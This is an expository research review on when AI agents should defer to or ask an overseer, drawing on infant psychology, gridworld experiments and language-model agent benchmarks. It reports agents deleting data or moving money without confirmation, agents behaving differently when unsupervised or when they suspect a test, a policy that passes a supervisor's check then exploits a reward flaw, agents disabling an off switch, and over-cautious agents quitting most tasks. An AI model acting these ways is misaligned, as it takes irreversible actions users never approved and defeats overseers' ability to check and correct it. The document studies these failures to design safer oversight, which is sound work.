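### When there is nobody to ask

An agent without a mentor can still abstain. *Learning When Not to Learn*, by Liaw and Plaut, studies this option and shows that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts on its first step can have an infinite expected loss from that step alone.

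The algorithm starts from a situation in which the agent already does well and draws a trusted region around it. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of T, the number of steps, which is about 9 for 10,000 steps and 14 for a million. The agent always abstains outside this region. It divides the region into small cells and acts in each one until the results show that acting there is harmful.

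The agent therefore still learns from its own mistakes, though the trusted region limits how bad they can be. If reward falls by at most one point per unit of distance, an agent with a million steps could lose about 14 points in a single step. It can make up for that loss if it earns up to a point on most other steps, unless the 14 points represent someone's life. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any particular error in their model stops being catastrophic if the run is long enough, and suggest studying inescapable traps instead.

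Abstaining can also work in practice. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested agents built on 12 language models in 144 simulated tasks with incomplete instructions, such as letting a delivery person into a house when two people have the same name. When they told the agents to quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information, safety scores rose by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. When they only mentioned that quitting was possible, safety rose by 0.17.

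The effect varied widely. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and more than doubled its safety score, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit. These models are now old, and another language model did the scoring. Helpfulness fell little, partly because the researchers chose tasks designed to go wrong, and most models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness to begin with. An agent that quit 72% of ordinary tasks would be far less useful.

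An agent must also abstain early enough. As *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out, one irreversible action can limit every later correction. For example, it is unsafe for an agent to stop after deleting the old copy of a file but before saving the new one.

Recent agents often fail to stop when they should. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that 75% of the unsafe actions it identified were irreversible, and that in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. The most common were overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. Noticing a mistake afterwards did little to help agents recover. In software engineering tasks, they recovered from their first mistake 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed it. In computer-use tasks, they recovered 18% of the time if they had noticed and 16% if they had not.

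### How realistic the assumptions are

Plaut and colleagues assume a mentor who is always available and never changes policy. A real person may give different answers to the same question when tired. The agent also applies each answer to similar situations, so one careless answer could mislead it in all of them.

The agent never stops asking the mentor for help, though it asks on a shrinking share of steps. In the example with a million steps, it asks more than 30,000 questions, most of them at random moments when everything is familiar. Users of coding agents soon stop reading such requests. Having to show an action instead of clicking "approve" should help, but the mentor may still answer without thinking.

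The agent must also measure perfectly how similar its situation is to the nearest precedent, though it does not need to know what makes two situations alike. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm, which would normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure of similarity would have to place the two spots far apart. But whoever designed that measure would already need to know about the jump, and such unknown dangers are the main reason to have a mentor.

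The most serious problem is the number of dimensions, n, which is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. In Plaut and colleagues' theorem, the limit on the share of steps with queries shrinks as T^(−1/(2n + 2)). Ignoring constants, this gives:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation (n) | Share of steps with queries after a million steps | Steps needed to reduce the share to 10% |
|---|---|---|
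| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 10 | 53% | 10^22 |
| 100 | 93% | 10^202 |

At ten steps a second, 10^22 steps would take about 30 trillion years. A small camera image contains thousands of numbers, so a robot that compared raw images would effectively have no guarantee of ever becoming independent.

These figures are upper limits for the worst case, and an agent could do better in a more predictable environment or with a compact description of its situation. Plaut and colleagues also suggest giving the agent recorded data before it starts, so that it doesn't have to ask about every kind of situation itself. They expect this to improve the limits significantly, but leave the proof to future work.

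## Whether deference can be learned instead of programmed

Frye and Feige wrote a rule that makes the Parenting agent consult its parent in a new situation. The agents of Plaut, Kosoy and their colleagues also follow written rules. This work supports the claim that an agent is safer with a rule for consulting an overseer, but it does not show that an agent without such a rule would learn to consult anyone.

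A learned habit of deferring might extend to dangers that nobody listed, while a programmed rule covers only the triggers its author thought of. Psychologists have disagreed about whether infants learn social referencing. Gewirtz and Peláez-Nogueras (1992), in *Social referencing as a learned process*, argued that they do, against the main theory of the time, which held that infants are born with the necessary responses. Goupil and colleagues' hidden-toy experiment gives learning some support, since infants who had not discovered that their parents would help turned to them no more often on harder trials than on easier ones.

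### Simulated infants and caregivers

Several simulations, including those in *The SocialAI School* and *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, give an agent a companion but no instruction to use it. Zhou, Doyle and colleagues modelled the bond between an infant and its caregiver in *Simulating variation in infant-caregiver attachment using reinforcement learning*. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) placed beginners among experts in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*.

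| Simulation | Environment | What earns reward | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The SocialAI School* | A gridworld room with a scripted companion | Eating a hidden apple | No apple in that attempt |
| *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* | A 3D room with two balls and a scripted caregiver | New or unpredictable experiences | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | A line of ten cells with a caregiver at one end | Exploring, and receiving comfort when distressed | Temporary distress |
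| Ndousse and colleagues | A gridworld with three goal tiles and expert agents | Visiting the tiles in a hidden order | A loss of 1.5 points per wrong tile |

None of these agents can make an irreversible error, because each attempt ends with a fresh start.

In the SocialAI School, an agent can reach an apple by using one of two objects, and a companion points to the right one. If the agent tries the wrong one, both objects lock until the next attempt. Agents practised with five kinds of object, and also learned to use a door when only one was present. They succeeded in 95.2% of these practice attempts. When they faced two doors and a companion pointing to one, they succeeded in 45.2% of attempts, no better than guessing.

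In another experiment in the same environment, the agent had to do something closer to asking for help. The companion gave hints only after the agent had made eye contact and said "Help, please", one of 64 phrases it could produce. Agents never learned this task when they trained on it alone, but they did when they also practised on easier versions, some of which required no request. They learned faster if the companion sometimes fetched the apple for them. Training on the full task alone probably failed because an agent that had to discover the eye contact, the phrase and the meaning of the hints all at once would almost never earn a reward by chance.

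Curiosity can also draw an agent towards a caregiver. The virtual infant in *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* received no external reward. It could start a game by pointing at the caregiver or at a ball. Infants that acted at random started a game in 39% of episodes, compared with 91% for those rewarded for novelty and 87% for those rewarded for uncertainty. But the caregiver attracted them because it made interesting things happen, and its reactions carried no judgement. An agent motivated only by curiosity would be just as attracted to an unexplored ledge.

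Zhou and colleagues did include hazards. The further their simulated infant moved from its caregiver, the more reward it earned for exploring and the more likely it was to meet a hazard. A hazard distressed it, which reduced its reward until it calmed itself or returned to a caregiver who comforted it. The infant learned over 10,000 episodes of 500 steps each.

The simulated infants developed patterns like those psychologists describe in real infants, although no rule specified any of them. If the caregiver always comforted them, infants that were slow to calm themselves explored and came back when distressed. If it comforted them on only 10% of steps, they came back and waited. If it always punished them, they avoided it when distressed and explored very little. Infants that calmed themselves easily stayed far away whatever the caregiver did. An infant with a 2% chance of calming down at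 each step stays distressed for 50 steps on average if nobody helps, but one with a 20% chance needs only five, so it gains little by going back.

These infants sought comfort after being hurt and never looked for advice beforehand. Still, the result for punishing caregivers suggests that if an overseer penalises an agent whenever it reports trouble, the agent may learn to avoid the overseer when it most needs help.

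### Learning by watching experts

The three goal tiles in Ndousse and colleagues' gridworld look alike, and the correct order for visiting them changes between episodes. An agent earns 1 point for the first tile it reaches and 1 more for each later tile in the right order. Experts move around the same room, but they have no incentive to teach, and the agent earns nothing for copying them. The agent can see how well others are doing because agents turn from red to blue as they collect rewards.

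Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning ignored the experts. In every training run, they learned to stop after the first tile, which guaranteed them 1 point. Part of the explanation lies in the standard update rule:

Δθ = α · Σ R_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

This is the COACH formula summed over all steps, with human feedback replaced by R_t, the reward the agent collects after step t. If an agent watches an expert unlock a door but earns no reward in that attempt, every R_t is zero and the policy does not change, even if what it saw was useful.

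Ndousse and colleagues therefore also trained the agent to predict what it would see next. To predict well, it had to anticipate the experts' movements, so it learned from watching them even when it earned no reward. Agents trained this way with experts did much better, and in most runs they ended up outperforming the experts. They waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties, then followed once the order was clear. They also followed new experts successfully in a maze and in a version with four tiles. This is better transfer than the SocialAI School found, perhaps because following a moving expert requires less interpretation than understanding a pointing gesture.

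The agents learned to rely on experts without being programmed to, but only under some conditions. They did not learn this when wrong tiles carried no penalty. When they always trained with experts, they eventually stopped exploring alone, which is cautious but not useful when no guide is present. Switching to a mixture of 75% solo and 25% shared episodes preserved their ability both to explore alone and to rely on experts. The experts still had to discover the right order by making mistakes, so if a wrong tile had been a real drop, they would have fallen instead of the beginners.

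### The circularity problem

The penalty made the experts worth following, but the agents had to experience it repeatedly to learn this. That is a problem when errors are irreversible, because an agent would learn to defer only after it had caused a disaster.

Before the disaster, experience can even teach the agent not to ask. A 1-point query was well worth making at the earlier ledge, where the agent had a 1% chance of losing 1,000 points. But an agent that crosses 20 such ledges without asking has about an 82% chance of having no accident (0.99^20). If it has none, then in its experience each query lost a point and nothing bad happened when it didn't ask. Reinforcement learning will make it ask less often, until it has an accident that may destroy it before it can learn from it.

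The argument rules out only one way of learning. An agent could still learn from small mistakes, simulated disasters or other people's accidents that it should ask for guidance. But it must then extend the lesson to a danger it has not experienced, and the simulations above give conflicting results on how well agents do that. Language models provide a larger test because they start with a great deal of written human experience.

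### Language models that ask people questions

Some agents learned to question people before today's language-model agents existed. Stanford HAI's *Is This a Deer I See?* (2022) describes one that spent eight months asking roughly 236,000 people about photographs on a social media platform. It learned which questions people would answer. "What type of animal is that?" might bring sarcasm or silence, while "Is that a dog I see?" was more likely to bring a correction. Its ability to recognise new visual information more than doubled during the experiment. However, the researchers built it to ask questions, so it never had to learn to ask instead of acting, and the worst result of a bad question was that nobody answered.

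Agents that write software or manage files do face that choice. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested it in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 300 programming and database tasks. They removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each task, such as how long a "quick pit stop" lasts, so that an agent usually discovered the gap only after starting work. The agent could ask a simulated person questions, but the person revealed a missing fact only if a question addressed it.

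Four leading models of the time solved 75 to 89% of tasks when they had all the facts, but only 4 to 24% when they had to decide what to ask. An agent needed every fact to solve a task, so missing one was enough to fail. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in database tasks. If it found each gap independently at that rate, it would find all four in a typical task about 14% of the time, and would do so at least once in three tries about 36% of the time. It solved 39% of those tasks within three tries.

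OpenAI's models rarely detected that anything was missing, while Claude sometimes did but continued anyway. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer. An agent therefore has to learn both to detect its uncertainty and to act on it.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model to ask better questions. It gained 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. Without the final reward, asking raises the expected score whenever the chance of addressing a gap is above 25%. After training on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and solved more new tasks. A model trained only on databases also improved at programming, and vice versa.

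This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach an agent when to ask, and that the skill can transfer. But the training rewarded questions directly, so the model did not have to discover their value from its own failures. The 25% threshold also does not change with the stakes, so a question with a 5% chance of preventing the deletion of a company's records would lose the model points on average.

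*When and What to Ask* (2026) rewards a model for correct answers and targeted questions, and penalises it for giving its final answer too soon. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) first trains models on selected conversations that include clarifying questions, then uses reinforcement learning with a simulated user. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) instead uses a programmed rule, instructing the model to score its own uncertainty about the request and to ask if the score passes a threshold. This rule still depends on something learned, because the model produces the score.

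### Questions that come too late

An agent that does ask may still ask too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information at different points. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three tries on one set of short tasks:

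| When the missing information arrived | Goal was missing | Input was missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Here "goal" means what the user wanted the agent to produce, and "input" means which data it should use. Knowing the goal from the start added 40 percentage points, but learning it 30% of the way through added only 10, because by then the agent had built much of its work on a wrong guess. The agent could often find the right data by itself, so information about inputs stayed somewhat useful for longer. Some groups were very small, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall decline.

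Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask questions, in 100 sessions per model on another set of tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. These agents resemble the infants who looked at their mothers only after moving onto the glass. Asking late about a report wastes work, but files deleted before the agent asks can't be recovered.

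### How often deployed agents stop

Developers can see how often agents ask questions in real use, outside benchmarks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so these questions come at least partly from training.

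When Claude Code stopped itself, the reason was seldom danger. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, about 0.8% (roughly 8,000) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The published figures do not show how often agents asked before taking these actions.

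Asking more questions on complex tasks is different from asking more on dangerous ones. A command to delete a folder is simple and unambiguous, but it can do harm if the user named the wrong folder. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect when it asks. Claude itself also classified the sessions, because privacy rules prevented people from inspecting them.

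Users leave many of the details to these agents between questions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that users made about 70% of decisions about what to do but only 20% of decisions about how to do it. Each user message led to about ten actions on average. A user who approves a plan to tidy up a project may therefore not see a step that deletes the wrong file.

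Tests with dangerous instructions give mixed results. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes models that deleted data on a large scale, transferred money and sent a public broadcast without asking for confirmation. In one case, all three models tested made a bank transfer straight after checking the balance. These are selected examples, so they show that the failure occurs but not how common it is.

Claude models did much better in simulations by Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*. Each scenario contained a serious problem that an agent could find by checking, such as a $1.2 million payment to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the required check in fewer than 1% of attempts. A learned habit of checking can therefore be strong, at least in tests that give the agent a reason to stop. But the newer Sonnet 5 acted unsafely in 33% of attempts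 at one kind of task, in which the harmful item was in a batch that someone had already reviewed.

### How agents unlearn asking

Liang and colleagues mainly found that a user can undo this habit by accident. They gave agents minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent finished the chore and wrote a note to itself for later sessions. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a high-stakes task.

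With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 66 to 81% of attempts, depending on the type of task, and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58%. The agents also skipped safety checks they could have run without disturbing anyone. The chores all involved code, but the effect was about as strong in everyday tasks.

Much of the damage occurred when the agents wrote the notes. In one note, an agent wrote that the user did not want to confirm actions such as deletions and that the agent should "just proceed." A model compared 599 notes with the original requests and rated 93% of the notes broader than what the user had said. Better notes would not fully solve the problem, because the two models still acted unsafely in 10 to 60% of attempts when they had the whole original conversation instead. The agents therefore also drew too broad a conclusion from an accurate record.

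The researchers designed the simulated scenarios to expose this failure, so it may be less common in ordinary use. It is still plausible, because users with approval fatigue are likely to tell an agent to stop asking, and the agent may then apply an instruction given in irritation over a trivial file to a payment. This is another form of the circularity problem, since the agent learns from harmless cases that asking is a nuisance.

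### Ways around the problem

In simulation, an agent can fall off a ledge many times without harm. Ndousse and colleagues' experts learned this way, with penalties that started small and grew as their skill improved. The method works if the agent learns to ask when it is unsure and much is at stake, because that lesson does not depend on the particular hazard. It fails if the agent learns only the simulated hazards, as the agents in the SocialAI School learned only the objects they had practised with. Designers can also simulate only the dangers they have thought of. The simulated users and helpers in the question-asking studies are unrealistic too, because they always know the answer and never get tired. An agent trained with them could come to rely too heavily on real people.

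A language model can also learn from disasters that happened to someone else. Its first stage of training, called pretraining, uses vast amounts of text, including many accounts of accidents and of people who were glad they checked. The low rate of unsafe actions without notes in Liang and colleagues' tests is consistent with this, but Anthropic also trains its models to ask, and the tests cannot separate the two causes. Knowledge learned from human text can also discourage questions. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models ask too little in programming tasks because they know so many common solutions that they confidently guess.

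A built-in bias to ask deals with the circularity most directly. An agent that starts by asking about everything can learn from the overseer's answers which questions are unnecessary, without having an accident. The Parenting agent learns this way. This takes up the overseer's time, and how much it takes depends on how bad a mistake would be.

The number of questions an agent needs to ask depends on the penalties for asking and for making a mistake. If a query deducts 1 point and a mistake would lose 10, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 10. After 29 approvals in a row for similar actions, the agent can reject a risk that high at the usual 5% significance level, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. If a mistake would lose 1,000 points, the agent must rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 approvals in a row. This calculation assumes that the overseer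 catches every mistake. Someone who has stopped reading the requests would approve all 3,000 too, so their approvals would not be evidence that the actions are safe.

An agent can safely learn to stop asking about toys, but it will rarely collect enough evidence to stop asking about ledges. For irreversible actions, a fixed check outside the model is better because a user's passing remark cannot remove it. Such checks are uncommon in the tools that language-model agents use. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined tools that can delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, and estimated that 90% of them have no confirmation step of their own. The application that runs the agent may still ask the user, but if it doesn't, the only safeguard is whatever habit of asking the model has learned.

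## What changes when the overseer is not watching

An agent that avoids danger only while someone is watching is not safe unsupervised. The visual cliff experiments can't show whether infants behave this way, because the mothers stayed in view throughout. Repacholi and Meltzoff (2007) tested this in *Emotional Eavesdropping* by varying whether an adult who had reacted to a toy could still see what the infant did with it.

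### An angry adult who looks away

Each 18-month-old infant sat on a parent's lap while an experimenter showed what a toy could do, for example by pressing a button with a stick to make it buzz. A stranger then came in, saw the experimenter do it again, and either scolded her angrily or commented calmly. The stranger used words that infants of this age rarely understand, so the infants had to rely on her face and tone. The stranger then fell silent with a neutral expression, and the infant had 20 seconds with the toy. Each infant saw three toys and scored a point for each action it copied.

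In some groups, the angry stranger left the room or turned her back before the infant got the toy. Repacholi, Meltzoff and Olsen, in *Infants’ Understanding of the Link Between Visual Perception and Emotion*, repeated the procedure in 2008 with a stranger who kept facing the infant but read a magazine or closed her eyes. The table shows the average number of actions copied, out of three:

| How the angry adult stopped watching | Infants per group | Calm adult could see | Angry adult could see | Angry adult could not see |
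|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the room | 32 | 2.28 | 1.69 | 2.78 |
| Turned her back | 24 | 2.33 | 1.67 | 2.71 |
| Read a magazine | 24 | 2.21 | 1.42 | 2.29 |
| Closed her eyes | 30 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 2.10 |

When the angry adult could see them, infants copied 0.6 to 1.0 fewer actions than when a calm adult could. They also waited three to six seconds before touching the toy, compared with about one second. Once she could no longer see them, her earlier anger had no detectable effect on how much they copied.

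None of the experiments included a calm adult who left or looked away. Infants copied slightly more after the angry adult had left than while a calm adult sat there, perhaps because a silent stranger is unsettling. Some of the difference between the last two columns may therefore come from being watched at all. Still, infants copied 93% of the actions after the angry adult had left, so any lasting effect of her anger was probably small.

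The infants seem to have expected trouble only if the adult was watching. Simply catching her mood would not explain this, because their faces showed no more distress after an angry exchange than after a calm one, and a bad mood should not have lifted when she closed her eyes. They are also unlikely to have forgotten her anger, since she was still sitting in front of them. They may have understood that she couldn't see with her eyes closed. A simpler explanation is that they took open eyes to mean she might deal with them next.

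Younger infants may be more cautious. In a later experiment described by the University of Washington, 150 infants aged 15 months copied freely when the angry adult left or turned her back. Most of them hesitated when she stayed and read a magazine, although this had not stopped the 18-month-olds. If this difference is real, the older infants were less restrained because they better understood what the adult could see. A more capable agent might likewise be better at finding moments when nobody is checking.

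The 18-month-olds still overlooked a lot. The adult could have looked up from the magazine at any moment, and the toys popped and buzzed, but the infants did not try to keep them quiet. Repacholi and colleagues note that from about 24 months, children increasingly obey prohibitions when no one is watching. That is about a year after most infants can use an adult's reaction to decide how to treat a toy.

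### Information or a threat of punishment

An infant can take an adult's anger to mean that a toy is harmful, or that the adult will be angry with anyone who plays with it. Suppose playing is worth 2 points to the infant. If the infant expects the toy to do 5 points of harm, playing is worth −3 whether or not anyone is watching. If the infant expects 5 points of punishment from the adult instead, playing is worth −3 when she is watching and 2 when she is not.

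The infants behaved as if they expected punishment. They had watched the experimenter use each toy three times, so they had good reason to think the toys were harmless. They also seem to have connected the anger with the action rather than the toy, because they touched the toy in 84% of trials even when the angry adult could see them. In a 2018 review, Repacholi and Meltzoff distinguish between using an emotional display to learn about an object and using it to predict what a person will do.

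To explore safely, an agent needs to learn about the object itself, not only how to avoid the overseer's disapproval, because a ledge is just as dangerous when the overseer is absent.

Infants may learn about objects better from an adult's fear than from anger. A frightened mother is not threatening her infant, so her expression is more likely to be about the thing she is looking at. However, these experiments used only anger, and in most studies of fear the adult stays in the room. The best evidence that a signal can still affect infants after the adult leaves is that 14-month-olds remembered an adult's reaction to a toy an hour later, when the adult was gone.

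That finding does not isolate the effect of the emotion, because the infants in the anger experiments also overheard a reaction meant for someone else. According to *The primacy of social over visual perspective-taking*, when an adult reacts to an object without addressing them, 14-month-olds tend to treat the expression as evidence of what that person likes. They are more likely to conclude that the object itself is good or bad if the adult addresses them. The effect of overheard fear might therefore fade when the adult leaves, while the effect of anger directed at the infant might not.

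An experiment with six groups of infants could separate these explanations. An adult would react to the same action with fear, anger or calm, addressing the infant in the same way each time, and would then either watch or leave. If infants take fear as information about the action, it should reduce copying by about the same amount whether the adult stays or leaves, while anger should reduce it only when she stays. If both effects disappear when she leaves, infants of this age probably treat any negative reaction as a fact about the adult.

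### The absent-supervisor gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test of the same problem for artificial agents. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. A shortcut crosses a yellow tile, where the agent loses 30 points only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half of the attempts, chosen at random, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there.

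The designers want the agent to avoid the tile every time. They therefore score it with a hidden performance function that always deducts the 30 points. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gives the totals for a version in which the safe route takes nine steps:

| | Shortcut | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with the supervisor present | 17 | 41 |
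| Reward with the supervisor absent | 47 | 41 |
| Hidden score in either case | 17 | 41 |

An agent that maximises reward takes the safe route when the supervisor is present and the shortcut when the supervisor is away. It earns 44 points on average, compared with 41 for an agent that always takes the safe route, but its average hidden score is only 29, while the other agent's is 41. Its learning algorithm has worked correctly, but the reward contains no information about the tile when the supervisor is away. Leike and colleagues compare this with the diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test.

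One suggested remedy is random inspection, which requires that the agent cannot tell when someone is checking. If the agent knows only that the supervisor is present with probability q, the shortcut is worth 47 − 30q on average. The safe route is then better whenever q is above 0.2, so checking slightly more than one attempt in five would be enough. But the agent may have to be caught several times before it learns, so inspection is a poor defence against irreversible errors.

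Another suggestion is to penalise the agent during training if its actions depend on whether the supervisor is present. This would make its behaviour consistent but not necessarily safe. If the supervisor is present half the time, always taking the shortcut earns 32 points on average, so a consistent agent does better on the safe route. If the supervisor is present one time in ten, always taking the shortcut earns 44 points on average, so a consistent agent would cross the tile even in front of the supervisor.

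### Parenting without a parent present

Frye and Feige tested the Parenting algorithm in this gridworld, with a penalty of 10 points instead of 30. The agents had already learned to solve mazes as quickly as possible, so they started with a reason to prefer the shortcut. Each agent then received answers to 50 queries with the supervisor present. When the researchers removed the supervisor, none of the 100 agents had a policy that crossed the yellow tile.

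The agents kept to the safe route because Parenting gives no feedback on unsupervised actions, so they could learn only from their parent's earlier preferences. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that crosses the tile unsupervised earns more reward and learns to do it again. A Parenting agent, in effect, treats its parent's judgement as information about the tile.

The test was easier than the original in one important way, because the agents received no training while the supervisor was absent. An ordinary agent trained only under supervision would probably also have kept to the safe route at first, but Frye and Feige do not report a comparison with one. The programmed parent again made no mistakes. Even with no violations in 100 trials, the true violation rate could be as high as about 3%.

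In four of the trials, the agent ran into a wall after the supervisor left. Red bars at the sides of the gridworld had marked the supervisor's presence, and removing them changed the agent's view enough to confuse it. Hitting a wall in a gridworld does no harm, but the same confusion beside a ledge could be fatal. An agent can therefore fail when unsupervised because the situation looks different, even if it has no incentive to misbehave.

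### How learning algorithms respond to blocked actions

Overseers who block actions can also give an agent a reason to avoid them. Whether it learns to do so depends on how its algorithm estimates the value of an action. After an agent takes action a in state s, receives reward R and arrives in state s′, two common algorithms move their estimate Q(s, a) towards these targets:

Q-learning: R + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

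Sarsa: R + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, whether or not the agent gets to take it. Sarsa usually uses the action taken next, even if an overseer substituted it. This is why the Q-learning agent in the earlier example kept returning to the kitchen where its adviser overruled it, while the other agent went to the hall.

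Orseau and Armstrong proved in 2016 that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa ignore interruptions of this kind, but standard Sarsa does not. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the result to overseers who change actions in any way, even after inspecting the agent's whole policy. It also studies algorithms that try out complete policies and keep those that receive the most reward. These algorithms account for every effect of the overseer, so they can learn both to avoid places where the overseer intervenes and to behave in ways that prevent an intervention.

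Langlois and Everitt showed the difference with an agent that chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. In either place, it can do the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Doing the task honestly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 point more in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what it would do in simulation. If the agent would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor stops it and the agent loses 3 points. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the place it did not choose.

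All 100 training runs of each algorithm produced the same behaviour. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task:

| Policy | Chosen place | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit and is stopped | −2.6 |
| Sarsa, using the actions that really happen | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit and is stopped | 0.6 |
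| Search over whole policies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest work everywhere, for comparison | Reality | Works honestly | Works honestly | 1.8 |

The search over whole policies found the most rewarding behaviour, which was to pass the supervisor's check and then exploit the flaw where it mattered. Sarsa avoided the check by staying in simulation. The Q-learning agent kept getting caught and earned little reward, but Langlois and Everitt call its behaviour arguably preferable because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

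But an algorithm that ignores changes to its actions also ignores damage to itself. Langlois and Everitt tested this in two other gridworlds from Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, the agent can earn a small reward by drinking whisky, which makes most of its later moves random. Q-learning left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Sarsa and the search over whole policies did the opposite.

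A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by deciding which changes the algorithm should treat as part of the world. If the agent records the move it intended after drinking instead of the random move it made, even Q-learning will learn that whisky is bad for it. But the designer has to identify each kind of damage in advance, and the approach does not work for every kind of intervention.

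The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent takes every action in every state infinitely often. This can't happen if an overseer always blocks the agent from stepping off a ledge. The agent's estimate of that step's value then stays at its starting point, or depends on how a neural network generalizes from other experience. If the estimate is too high, the agent will keep trying to step off and will succeed once nobody is there to block it. For irreversible errors, an agent that doesn't learn from its overseer's blocks is therefore safe only while the blocking continues.

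Saunders and colleagues dealt with this by penalizing the agent for each blocked action. The penalty is part of the reward, so Q-learning takes it into account as well. But if the agent can tell where the overseer is watching, the penalty creates the same incentive as in the absent-supervisor gridworld. Parenting avoids that incentive by giving no reward at all. Frye and Feige also tested it in the off-switch gridworld, and none of 100 agents learned to press the button.

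### Language models that may know they are being tested

Language models make the problem harder because they can often tell from a task's wording whether it is a test. Developers and outside researchers have found models that mention this in their reasoning, and some models behave better when they believe they are being evaluated. Test results may therefore overstate how safely a model behaves in ordinary use. Random inspection also becomes less useful if the inspected tasks look different from the rest.

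When people's ratings serve as a model's reward, the model can also learn to please the evaluator, for instance by agreeing with a user who is wrong. When the evaluator overlooks a mistake, the model is in effect unsupervised. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a confident answer that looks right, 0 for one the evaluator recognises as wrong, and 0.5 for admitting that it doesn't know. If it has no idea of the answer, bluffing will score higher on average than admitting this whenever the evaluator misses more than half of such errors.

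Gallego tried giving language models a separate signal about danger. The models planned complete routes through the absent-supervisor gridworld in rounds of three attempts. After each round, they wrote rules for themselves based on what had happened. Some saw only their reward, while others also received a warning after any step that incurred the hidden penalty. The table gives the median hidden score from three runs of each method, with the range in brackets. A score of 41 means the model took the safe route in all three final attempts, and a score of 17 means it never did.

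| What the model could learn from | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, only fixed instructions | 17 (17–17) | 17 (17–17) |
| Its reward | 17 (17–17) | 41 (17–41) |
| Its reward and the danger warnings | 25 (17–41) | 41 (41–41) |

Warnings worked in every run for Gemini but in only one of three for Claude. The paper's text lists 41 for both models, which does not match these figures. Claude's visible rewards imply that it often crossed the tile and incurred the penalty with the supervisor present, so the low scores are not evidence of scheming.

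The warnings helped more clearly in the off-switch gridworld, where Claude usually took a longer route to press the button. When Claude received a warning for pressing it, Claude avoided the button in the final round of all three runs.

These warnings came from a program that saw every attempt, including those without a supervisor in the gridworld. The method therefore still needs an overseer who can recognise danger, though the overseer need not explain it or suggest an alternative. The overseer must also seldom raise false alarms. In a separate test, Claude's score in the absent-supervisor gridworld fell from 41 to 17 when at least a fifth of harmless steps also triggered a warning.
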